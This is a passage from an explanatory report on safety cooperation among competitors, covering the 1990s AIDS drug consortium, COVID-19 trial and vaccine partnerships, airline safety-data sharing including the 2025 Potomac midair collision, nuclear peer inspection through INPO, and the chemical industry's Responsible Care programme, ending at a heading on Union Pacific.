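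BioWorld's *Drug companies unite to fight AIDS* describes the terms of the companies' AIDS collaboration. Members would compare early results in patients and supply one another with compounds, and their leading scientists expected to meet about six times a year. They would not share basic research, commercial plans or data from the large trials that confirm whether a drug works. The collaboration also excluded vaccines.

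Accounts differ on how long the companies took to agree. BioWorld reports more than a year of formal negotiations, while *Roundtable for the Development of Drugs & Vaccines Against Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome* (Hardy, 1994) reports about six weeks for the contract. Both may be right if the companies settled the principles first and then drafted quickly. Industry representatives contrasted the six weeks with the roughly one year needed to negotiate a research agreement with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. NIH agreements could require a "reasonable" price for any resulting drug and left some patent rights uncertain. Under the ICC contract, each company kept the rights to its own compound.

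The group's first trial plan angered some AIDS activists. It would have given each three-drug combination to 100 patients, with no comparison group. In *ICC's Brainchild Designed to Show Every Drug and Every Combination a Success*, Ravitch wrote that the plan was "designed only to produce good news". The companies replied that a comparison group would make the study harder to run.

BioWorld reported that 225 patients in the trial that went ahead would take AZT and a second approved drug, ddC, for 48 weeks, together with saquinavir, nevirapine or a placebo. The four drugs came from three companies, and an outside contractor ran the trial.

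The scientific literature contains little about the trial. CDEK's registry record, *The Safety and Effectiveness of Retrovir Plus HIVID*, marks it as completed but has no results, and another trial listing, Syfrah, gives only a conference abstract as a publication. A different study did more to change treatment. Hammer (1997) gave 1,156 patients either two older drugs or the same two with Merck's indinavir. AIDS or death occurred in 11 per cent of patients on two drugs and 6 per cent of those on three. Harrington (1997) notes in *It's time to change the standard of care for people with AIDS* that the government's own AIDS trials network ran that study.

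Rivalry contributed more to the development of indinavir than the ICC did. Invention & Technology's *War Against Hiv* describes how Merck sped up its search in 1991 after hearing that the Swiss company Roche might have a drug of the same type. Merck's chemists then combined parts of their own failed compound with elements of Roche's.

The ICC may still have helped its members choose which combinations to test. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1992* (1996) shows that it had added smaller biotechnology firms and planned several more trials, and it was still filing notices in November 2001. But it made little lasting impression. When two of its members, Gilead and Bristol-Myers Squibb, agreed in 2004 to develop a single daily pill, the Los Angeles Times article *Drug Makers to Team on AIDS Pill* called their agreement the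 first collaboration by competing AIDS drug makers.

### Testing rivals' drugs in one trial

The ICC called its trial plan a master protocol, and in 2020 the American government adopted the same approach for COVID-19. A master protocol is a single plan for testing several treatments, often against one shared control group, whose members receive a placebo or the usual care. Researchers can drop a drug that fails and add a new one without designing another trial.

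Drug trials that share a control group need fewer patients. If four companies each test a drug on 100 people and compare them with 100 controls of their own, they need 800 people in total. Sharing one control group of 100 would reduce that to 500.

They can save a little more by enlarging the control group, because every comparison uses it. The uncertainty in comparing n people on a drug with c controls depends on 1/n + 1/c, which is 0.02 in each separate trial. With 75 people on each drug and 150 controls, 1/75 + 1/150 is also 0.02. The joint trial then needs 450 people instead of 800 to be as precise as the four separate trials, and two-thirds of its participants receive a drug instead of half.

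Sharing a control group also means that if its members happen to recover unusually well, all four drugs will look worse than they are. Researchers must also compare a drug that joins late with controls who enrolled at the same time, since the virus and the usual care may have changed. The main drawback for a company is that it can no longer choose the comparison that suits its drug, and doctors can see its results beside a rival's.

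NIH launched Accelerating COVID-19 Therapeutic Interventions and Vaccines (ACTIV) on 17 April 2020. The partnership included more than 30 organisations, among them government agencies, universities and drug companies, according to Draghia-Akli, Read and Hughes (2024) in *Overview of ACTIV trial-specific lessons learned*. ACTIV ran 11 master protocols, tested 37 treatments and enrolled over 26,000 people, according to *ACTIV trials*, a review of the programme that used information up to May 2023. Only two of the trials were still enrolling at the time of the review.

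One ACTIV trial gave hospital patients drugs from Johnson & Johnson, Bristol-Myers Squibb and AbbVie and compared each with placebo. None clearly shortened recovery time, the trial's main measure. Fewer patients died on the Johnson & Johnson and Bristol-Myers Squibb drugs than on placebo, but that evidence is weaker because deaths were a secondary measure. Other ACTIV trials found that an Eli Lilly antibody did not help hospital patients and that ivermectin did not speed recovery in people with milder illness. In another, full doses of the blood thinner heparin helped moderately ill hospital patients but not critically ill ones. The negative findings let doctors stop using treatments that did not work.

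ACTIV's organisers had to build the hospital networks while they were designing the trials. Britain's publicly funded RECOVERY trial, which ran in National Health Service hospitals, moved faster. By June 2020 it had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. RECOVERY also tested several treatments under one protocol, but without a partnership of drug companies. Ready access to patients probably mattered more for speed than the companies' willingness to cooperate.

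### Merck makes a rival's vaccine

Drug companies later shared production. On 2 March 2021 President Biden announced that Merck would help make Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Marquardt (2021) reports in *Biden set to announce vaccine manufacturing partnership between Merck and Johnson & Johnson* that officials had arranged the deal and expected it to raise supply quickly. The government offered Merck up to $268.8 million to adapt existing plants for COVID-19 vaccines and medicines. Merck would use two of these plants to produce the Johnson & Johnson vaccine's active substance and fill vials, according to CPHI Online's *Merck agrees to support Johnson & Johnson in vaccine manufacturing deal*.

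Merck had little to lose by helping. It had abandoned its own two COVID-19 vaccines in January after weak early results, which left it with expertise and factory space but no competing product. Johnson & Johnson had to show its process to a large competitor, but in return it expected to supply more than it had promised.

The partnership ended in a legal dispute. Johnson & Johnson began arbitration against Merck in October 2022, and Merck responded with counterclaims. Fox Business' *J&J slashes production of its unpopular COVID-19 shot* reports that neither company disclosed what the dispute was about. Johnson & Johnson was also ending contracts with other manufacturers, including Sanofi's because demand had fallen. A dispute over who should pay for unwanted capacity would fit that timing, but the companies did not confirm it.

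### The mix-up in Baltimore

AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson shared a factory but no research. Both hired Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, to make vaccine at its Bayview plant in Baltimore, so each depended on Emergent's safety culture and its ability to keep their products apart.

In March 2021 Emergent accidentally mixed AstraZeneca material into Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, contaminating 15 million doses, according to *Emergent's Covid vaccine problems more extensive than previously known*. The plant stopped production for three months. None of the contaminated doses reached the public, according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*.

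The mix-up received the most attention, but the doses it contaminated equalled only about 3 per cent of those the plant lost. The Hill's *Almost 400M COVID vaccine doses destroyed at Emergent BioSolutions facility* gives the breakdown from a congressional investigation. Poor quality control ruined about 240 million doses in late 2020 and early 2021 and another 90 million later, while about 60 million expired in quarantine. In August 2022 the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) reported another 135 million lost doses, bringing the total to 525 million.

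The investigators, who worked for two Democratic-led committees, found that the government had chosen Emergent despite a history of serious deficiencies. Senior executives had received warnings about quality for years, according to AP's *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker*, and the company collected $330 million in public money before the government ended its contract. The investigators also found that before a Food and Drug Administration visit in February 2021, employees removed tags that marked batches of Johnson & Johnson vaccine as possibly faulty, according to Maryland Matters' *Congressional Report*.

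After the mix-up, the government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of vaccine production at the plant and had AstraZeneca's production moved elsewhere. This removed the danger of mixing the two vaccines but did not fix the poor habits among Emergent's staff. Emergent made the last 135 million rejected doses between August 2021 and February 2022, after the plant had reopened. A client reading Emergent's written procedures would not have learned that its staff were willing to hide problems from an inspector.

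Johnson & Johnson ended its contract with Emergent in 2022, complaining that the company had failed to supply vaccine. Emergent replied that Johnson & Johnson had bought less than the promised minimum and owed it $420 million. Johnson & Johnson paid $50 million to settle, according to Fierce Pharma's *Johnson & Johnson pays $50M to resolve its ugly divorce with Emergent BioSolutions*.

### Two development partnerships

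Pfizer and BioNTech, a German biotechnology company, went much further and developed a vaccine together. They had been working since 2018 on an influenza vaccine based on messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions that cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus. In March 2020 they agreed to work on COVID-19 as well. BioNTech had the mRNA technology, while Pfizer could run a trial with tens of thousands of people and manufacture on a large scale. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December 2020, and the two companies shared the profits equally.

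The two companies had much less to reconcile than rivals that join forces during an emergency, because neither had to drop a competing vaccine and their scientists already knew one another. Their success is good evidence for forming a partnership before an emergency, but weaker evidence that established competitors can form one after it begins.

Sanofi and the British company GSK are a better test because they were two of the world's largest vaccine makers. In April 2020 they agreed to combine Sanofi's vaccine with a GSK ingredient that strengthens the immune response. That December they announced a long delay because the vaccine had worked poorly in older adults, partly because the dose was too weak. European regulators did not approve a vaccine from the partnership until November 2022, almost two years after the leaders' vaccines, even though both companies were experienced and had contributed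 complementary parts. A company working alone could have made the same dosing mistake, so the delay does not show that pooling slowed them down.

### The pool that the main vaccine makers did not join

In May 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) and Costa Rica set up a much wider kind of sharing, the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP). Through it, developers could voluntarily license patents and pass on know-how and data to qualified manufacturers anywhere. Nearly 45 countries endorsed the pool, according to WHO's *C-TAP*, but Devex's *WHO and Costa Rica launch COVID-19 Technology Access Pool* noted at the launch that the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Switzerland were missing. Those countries were funding vaccine research or were home to large drug companies.

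Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the idea of pooling patents "nonsense" and "dangerous". Drug-company executives argued that patents gave them a reason to risk money on new products, and that removing this protection in one emergency would discourage investment in the next. Pink Sheet's *Pharma Snubs WHO Call To Pool COVID-19 Patents* reported that the industry also rejected the pool as a "one-size-fits all" approach. Companies preferred to choose their own partners. AstraZeneca, for example, licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute of India, which made more than a billion doses.

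The critics replied that companies were protecting future profits. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaccine companies and the U.S. government snubbed WHO initiative to scale up* (2021), Matthew Kavanagh, a health policy scholar, said that mRNA might also yield treatments for malaria, HIV and cancer, and asked, "Who wouldn't want to keep that monopoly?" Pfizer answered that it had set aside 36 per cent of its doses for low- and middle-income countries and would supply up to 40 million to COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing programme, in 2021. Those countries have more than 80 per cent of the world's people, and 40 million doses would fully vaccinate only 20 million people.

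*Make pooling work to end pandemics* (Wemos, 2022) argued that such a pool could increase world production and make poorer countries less dependent on imports. The companies were right that production needed more than patents. Moderna, the other successful mRNA company, promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach other manufacturers its process. Afrigen, a South African company working with WHO, had made a laboratory-scale copy of Moderna's vaccine by early 2022, but was still a long way from commercial production. This also supports the critics on one point, because C-TAP asked companies to share the know-how that manufacturers lacked as well as patents.

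C-TAP received little, and most of it came late. In May 2022, NIH licensed 11 technologies to it (Medicines Patent Pool, 2022). In August 2023, Taiwan's Medigen became the first private vaccine maker to join, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO secures first COVID-19 vaccine licence from private pharmaceutical company*. By then, people in seven countries had received just over three million doses of Medigen's vaccine.

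One of the NIH technologies was a stabilised form of the spike protein, the part of the virus that most of the vaccines are based on. Several competing vaccines already used it. As with penicillin, rivals had benefited from the same public research without having to reveal much to one another.

### Was it better to have several vaccines?

AIDS drug makers needed one another's products because patients had to take several drugs at once. A COVID-19 vaccine could work alone, so a company with a promising design had less to gain from a rival's. A successful vaccine could also earn a lot of money, and Pfizer's brought in more than $36 billion in 2021. The pandemic threatened everyone, but a company that shared nothing would still be protected if a competitor's vaccine ended the pandemic. Governments reduced the financial risk of working separately by paying for development or ordering doses before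 the trials finished. Competition law was probably not the main obstacle to pooling, since the US Justice Department told some drug makers in 2020 that it would not challenge certain kinds of cooperation.

Working separately had an advantage while nobody knew which design would succeed. Suppose each of six vaccines has a 30 per cent chance of working, and their chances are independent. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. To match that, a single joint project would have to be almost three times as likely to succeed as each separate one. The real chances were not independent, because most of the vaccines used the spike protein and could all have failed if it had been a poor target.

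The results support making several separate attempts. In their main trials, the mRNA vaccines from Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna each prevented more than 90 per cent of COVID-19 cases. CureVac, a German company with long experience of mRNA, used a different form of mRNA, and its vaccine prevented only about 48 per cent of cases, although it was tested against newer variants. If the developers had merged their projects in early 2020 and chosen CureVac's design, the world might have waited much longer for a good vaccine.

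That advantage shrank once trials had identified vaccines that worked. Manufacturing capacity was then scarce, so a rival's factory was more useful than another experimental design. Merck and Sanofi offered their factories in early 2021, after their own vaccines had failed or fallen behind. Governments could have planned for this in 2020 by requiring the companies they funded to help make the successful vaccines if their own failed.

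## How do competing airlines and nuclear operators share safety knowledge?

Competing American airlines share near-miss reports and flight recorder data, and American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Both arrangements followed accidents involving a hazard that one company had already encountered but another had not heard about. Sharing has been easier in these industries than among makers of rubber or vaccines because describing a hazard reveals few commercial secrets. However, people have not always acted on the information they shared.

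### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud. When the plane was at 7,000 feet, a controller cleared it for its approach, according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*. The crew descended to 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer to the airport, and flew into a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. In *Trans World Airlines, Inc. Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, named the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause. A poor chart and confusion over air traffic terms had helped mislead the crew.

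Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same fate on the same approach. *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), an issue of NASA's safety bulletin CALLBACK, reports that the pilots told United about the incident anonymously, which the airline had just begun encouraging crews to do. United alerted its other pilots and notified the FAA. But the industry had no accepted way to get such a warning to every airline quickly, even when, as here, the airline was not hiding it from competitors.

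The FAA announced a national reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to collect and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA designed it for anyone in aviation, including controllers and mechanics. The FAA pays for it, and NASA removes names from the reports. In its first 20 years the system handled more than 338,000 reports without revealing a reporter's identity, and its staff sent out more than 2,500 alerts.

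People who send safety reports to NASA get only limited immunity. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who broke a rule by mistake can also avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days, if the FAA has not found that pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA may still record the violation.

### Adding flight recorders and a neutral custodian

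A reporting system misses whatever people fail to notice or prefer not to mention. Airlines therefore began to examine flight-recorder data from routine flights as well. Software checks the data for signs of trouble, such as an aircraft descending faster than 1,500 feet a minute for three seconds or more within 500 feet of the ground. Airlines also set up their own confidential reporting programmes, in which managers, the union and the FAA review each report together.

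Legal protection took a long time to arrange. AeroSafety World's *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* (2008) reports that the FAA, airlines and pilots' unions spent about ten years on discussions and rules before the FAA issued its guidance on flight-recorder monitoring in 2004. By 2008, 20 American airlines monitored their recorders routinely and 61 had reporting programmes.

Airlines also needed a way to agree on remedies. After several crashes in 1996, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which studies hazards and recommends changes, called safety enhancements, that airlines adopt voluntarily.

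CAST at first focused on the common causes of past accidents, but this worked less well as accidents became rarer. In August 2006 a Comair jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, after its crew tried to take off from the wrong runway. Analysts then searched 5.4 million records and found 116 earlier events of the same kind. Jay Pardee, the FAA official in charge of safety analysis, told AeroSafety World that probably no single airline's database contained more than one. An airline that studied only its own records could therefore have missed the pattern.

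The FAA and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in October 2007 to search many databases together. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA, acts as neutral custodian. Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE and keeps its original data on a server at its own site. Software removes identifying details and sends encrypted data one way to MITRE, which combines them with radar, weather and other records. A joint government and industry board decides which hazards to study. The number of participating airlines grew from seven in April 2008 to 45 by 2024.

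| Information | Who holds it | How the rules protect those who supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to NASA | NASA | NASA removes names, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement |
| Employees' reports to their airline | The airline | Neither the airline nor the FAA may base discipline on an accepted report |
| Flight-recorder data | The airline | The FAA sees combined trends instead of named pilots' flights |
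| Pooled data in ASIAS | Airlines and MITRE | Members see combined results and may use them only for safety |

The protection for reports to an airline has exceptions. The reviewing committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, apparent crimes, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. Without these exceptions, a pilot could escape punishment for almost anything by reporting it first.

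ASIAS lets airlines make comparisons they could not make alone. *Common Cause* (Rosenkrans, 2009) quotes a Southwest manager who had seen the airline's figures improve for years without knowing whether they were good. Through ASIAS, Southwest could compare its own rate of hurried landings, for example, with the average for all members.

However, anonymity makes the analysis harder. ASIAS analysts could not match a pilot's account with the recorder data from the same flight. Airlines also had different aircraft and recorded data of different quality, so Southwest had to check whether the comparisons measured the same thing. PSA Airlines later told investigators that its data took three to six months to appear in ASIAS after submission.

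The public sees very little of this material. In August 2025, the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* proposed to indefinitely protect from disclosure information held by the body that now oversees CAST and ASIAS, including which companies had adopted a recommended safety enhancement. The FAA argued that companies would share less if they feared publicity or other uses of the data. That is probably true, but passengers cannot find out from these records whether their airline has adopted a voluntary measure.

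### How a false alarm changed the altitudes that controllers use

The first study the ASIAS board ordered began with complaints from pilots about frequent terrain warnings as they approached airports near mountains, often when they were in no immediate danger. Equipment on the aircraft sounds these warnings when it calculates that the aircraft is too close to the ground or approaching it too fast. Crews who hear many needless warnings may stop reacting to them. Southwest's safety director told Rosenkrans that some of its crews had judged there was no hazard and carried on.

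The board approved the study in December 2007. Analysts used flight recorder data to plot where the warnings had sounded on a terrain map, then added radar tracks and the minimum vectoring altitudes, the lowest heights to which controllers may direct aircraft in each area. At one airport, on a day picked at random, at least six arriving aircraft had flown below these minimums.

Several problems had combined. Some minimum altitudes did not suit the surrounding terrain. Controllers had given some flights sharp turns or steep descents, and older warning software was more likely to give needless warnings. An airline that looked only at its own data might have blamed its pilots and retrained them. Don Gunther of Continental Airlines, who co-chaired CAST, said no airline working alone would have discovered the problem with the altitudes, which only the FAA could correct.

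The analysts had first recognised the pattern near Oakland, California, and the FAA then looked for it at every American airport with airline service. On 6 August 2009, CAST adopted a remedy, described in its *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018). The FAA had a year to study the altitudes at the worst sites and another year to change them, and CAST later marked both steps complete. The whole remedy needed the equivalent of about two full-time staff, all from the government. Other remedies included satellite-guided routes around high ground and a request that airlines install newer software.

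Pardee predicted that the full set of changes would eliminate more than 98 per cent of the needless warnings. CAST's *SE185* reports that warnings fell at every airport it monitored after the new routes came in, but gives no figures. By 2024 pilots and controllers nationwide were again reporting more low-altitude and terrain alerts. MITRE (2024) suggested this might be because people had become more aware of the risk and traffic had recovered after the pandemic. The remedy seems to have helped at the airports it covered, but nobody has published enough data to check Pardee's prediction.

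### Did CAST make flying 83 per cent safer?

The usual evidence that this sharing works is an 83 per cent fall in the fatality risk of American commercial flying between 1998 and 2008. The FAA is more careful about the cause than many people who repeat the number, and its *Out Front on Airline Safety* credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". NHTSA (2016), the road safety regulator, used the same wording when it described what carmakers could learn from aviation.

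The figure measures fatality risk, but the officials' original goal was 80 per cent fewer fatal accidents per million flight hours by 2007, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Fatality risk also depends on the share of people on board who die, so a crash that kills half of them counts half as much as one that kills everyone.

Major crashes are so rare that a few can change the result a great deal. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 serious accidents over those 23 years, which add up to only 13.9 full planeloads, or about 0.6 a year. A single crash with no survivors would have added as much to the total as 20 average months.

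Flying was also becoming safer in countries where CAST had no formal role. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the worldwide risk of dying on a scheduled flight has halved about every ten years for five decades. AeroSafety World gives the risk as one death per 1.3 million passenger boardings in 1988–1997 and one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007, a fall of 52 per cent. If American risk had only halved, 50 per cent of it would have remained in 2008, not the 17 per cent the FAA reported. The general trend could therefore account for more than half of the improvement. The comparison is rough, because the world figures include American flights and some foreign airlines adopted CAST's measures.

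Better equipment is another likely cause. The crash of TWA 514 had led to calls for terrain-warning systems as well as confidential reporting, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*. Federal rules later required airliners to carry modern versions. AeroSafety World reported in 2009 that no aircraft with a working modern system had ever flown into the ground under its crew's control. CAST had also recommended the equipment, so it is hard to divide the credit between the regulation and the voluntary programme.

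Pilots had also been making fewer mistakes before CAST could have had much effect. *Pilot error in air carrier mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) examined 558 American airline mishaps. Pilot error played a part in 42 per cent of those in 1983–87 and 25 per cent in 1998–2002. The overall mishap rate barely changed, but most mishaps are not fatal, and their trend may differ from that of fatal accidents.

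Nobody has isolated CAST's share of the 83 per cent. The terrain study is better evidence that pooling helps, because it found a specific fault that individual airlines had missed and that the FAA then corrected.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was above the maximum height for its route, which passed close to the jet's approach path.

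*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final report, describes years of warnings in separate databases. The table lists some of them and who had access before the accident.

| Source | Close encounters near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | 85 close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Each airline for its own reports, and ASIAS |
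| Flight recorders | 78 urgent collision alarms caused by helicopters, 2021 to 2024 | Each airline for its own flights, and ASIAS |
| Radar data that ASIAS analysed | 15,214 passes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| Radar system used mainly to study traffic flow | 348 passes within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic staff |
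| Army near-miss reports | None | The Army |

The 15,214 passes amounted to about one for every 62 airline take-offs and landings. Many may have been legal, because controllers could make helicopter pilots responsible for avoiding aircraft they could see. But 85 are much harder to dismiss, because the two aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

Having a neutral custodian did not help much, because no one regularly looked for this hazard. ASIAS could obtain the radar data but did not routinely check them for close passes. It had noticed clusters of collision alarms near bridges along the river. It had little alarm data from closer to the runway, because the urgent alarms, which tell pilots to climb or descend, do not sound below 900 feet during a descent. A milder alert works at lower altitudes, but about half the airline aircraft using the airport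 did not record it.

Reagan National would have looked safer than average in the usual comparison between airports, partly because pilots' urgent alarms did not work where the danger was greatest. Pilots near the airport received 13.9 of these alarms per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257.

The companies and the Army each had only some of the information. PSA studied its own pilots' reports and the alarm data from ASIAS, but could not see the radar data and did not identify the danger. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, and the battalion that flew the route had no hazard reports on file about the route. The Army also did not use flight recorders to check how its helicopters were flying. Defense Department policy required a programme of such checks, but an Army official testified that nobody had funded it. In a later analysis of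 523 helicopter flights along the stretch where the collision happened, 49 per cent had exceeded the height limit at least once.

Helicopter crews often did not know they had set off an alarm in an airliner, because their own aircraft had no matching equipment. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning of its part in these events, but nobody had a regular process for telling the others.

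The FAA had the most information and the power to move the route. Its software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers classified none of them as near collisions. The reviewers mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule. The agency also had no standard definition of when aircraft were too close, so it could not easily compare airports or track the risk over time.

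Controllers at the airport understood the problem without this analysis. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided there in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the route. FAA managers did not adopt the proposal, and the controllers recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked for hotspot warnings on the pilots' chart, but the FAA refused because "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement". Investigators found no evidence that the agency had carried out its required annual reviews of the route charts. Some staff said they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

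Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that the FAA expected airlines to share hazards with outsiders but did not set the same rule for its own air traffic organisation. The difficulty was already clear in 2009, when ASIAS finished a national study of collision alarms that mentioned conflicts with helicopters and Pardee told Rosenkrans, "This one will be hard." Correcting the terrain altitudes had taken the work of about two people and inconvenienced almost nobody. Separating traffic in Washington would have meant restricting government and military helicopters or reducing the flow of airliners. That probably explains much of the difference in how the FAA responded to the two problems.

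The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's placement of the helicopter route and its failure to review data and act on recommendations among the probable causes, and the absence of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. The board asked the FAA to define a close encounter, publish a database of them and promptly tell everyone involved in an alarm or near collision. The FAA could publish the radar data without breaking any promise to the airlines, because it collects the data itself. It has since announced a single safety management system for the whole agency, replacing work that five divisions had done separately.

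### Nuclear operators inspect one another

The nuclear industry had a warning similar to the United crew's. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send other plants clearer instructions. It had not done so by 28 March 1979, when the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators there made a similar mistake, and about half the reactor core melted.

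The presidential commission that investigated the accident called on the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to it. INPO circulates incident reports, much as NASA's system does, and also sends inspectors to the plants.

An INPO team spends about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff on loan from other operators, watches people work and compares the plant with the best in the industry as well as with the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the operators' chief executives at a private annual meeting, so those with poor grades have them shown to their peers.

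Operators also face financial pressure. They own a mutual insurance company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance, with a maximum of well over $100 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully its competitors run their plants, a dependence reflected in the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

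Embarrassment and insurance were not always enough to make operators improve. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then took the matter to the company's directors, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator, which could close a plant when persuasion failed.

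American nuclear plants have run much more reliably since INPO began. They produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in 2002, and emergency shutdowns became far less common. Much as with CAST, some of the improvement had other causes. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, plant staff gained experience, and owners had more to gain from keeping reactors running as electricity markets opened to competition.

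### The hole at Davis-Besse

INPO's most serious known failure came at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. In March 2002 workers found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from a cracked fitting and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water.

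The leak had probably lasted for years, so INPO's teams had visited while the damage was growing. The signs included rust and boric acid deposits where they should not have been. INPO did not get the company, FirstEnergy, to deal with the cause. The NRC also missed the corrosion, and in late 2001 it let the plant postpone an inspection of the fittings by several weeks. FirstEnergy's own investigation concluded that managers had put production ahead of safety and had done little more than the rules required.

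Davis-Besse was a failure of safety culture. An inspector who stays for two weeks may see careful work and tidy procedures without learning that staff have grown used to a recurring leak. The plant stayed shut for two years, and INPO responded in 2004 with a set of principles for safety culture and gave the subject more weight in its inspections.

Confidential grades may have made such a failure easier to overlook. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO's reports from a campaign group because the institute had provided them voluntarily and in confidence. Operators can speak more frankly to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. But people living near a plant cannot tell when its grade is falling, so they cannot press the company or the regulator to respond.

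### The chemical industry without inspectors

Chemical companies tried to police themselves with much weaker enforcement. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. Members had to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours. At first they assessed their own progress, with no outside inspection, and the association did not expel companies for doing badly. AI companies planning their own standards body face the same choice between inspection and self-assessment.

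Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the emissions that American chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant's total with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than similar companies that did not. Once the programme was running, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that some companies were using membership to improve their image without doing the work, because nobody punished them for it.

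A simple comparison like this might lead us to blame the programme for problems that members already had when they joined. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the type of company that joined, they used differences in the outside pressure on companies to join. Members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

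Accidents showed the opposite pattern. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2005 and estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. The estimate is surprisingly large for a programme without inspectors, and its accuracy depends on how well their method accounted for companies' reasons for joining.

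Both results could be right. An explosion can kill a company's workers, destroy its plant and make the news, so managers have strong reasons to use good advice on preventing one. Routine pollution does less obvious damage to the company, and cutting it can be expensive. If so, sharing advice is enough when a company already wants to solve the problem, but inspection matters more when it doesn't want to pay for a fix.

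INPO also had an easier job than the chemical association. It dealt with a few dozen operators running similar reactors, all of which could lose public support because of one accident. Chemical companies made thousands of different products, and many competitors did not belong to the association. The pollution studies' results apply only to the programme in its original form, because their data ended before the association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s.

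## What happens to safety when two organisations become one?

Competing airlines and nuclear operators can share safety information and still keep their own procedures. Two companies that merge must eventually settle on one set, usually without halting operations. Investigators have studied in detail how this went wrong at Union Pacific, an American railway, in the 1990s and at the oil company BP in the 2000s. Both companies were also cutting costs, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from merging.

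### Union Pacific takes over Southern Pacific

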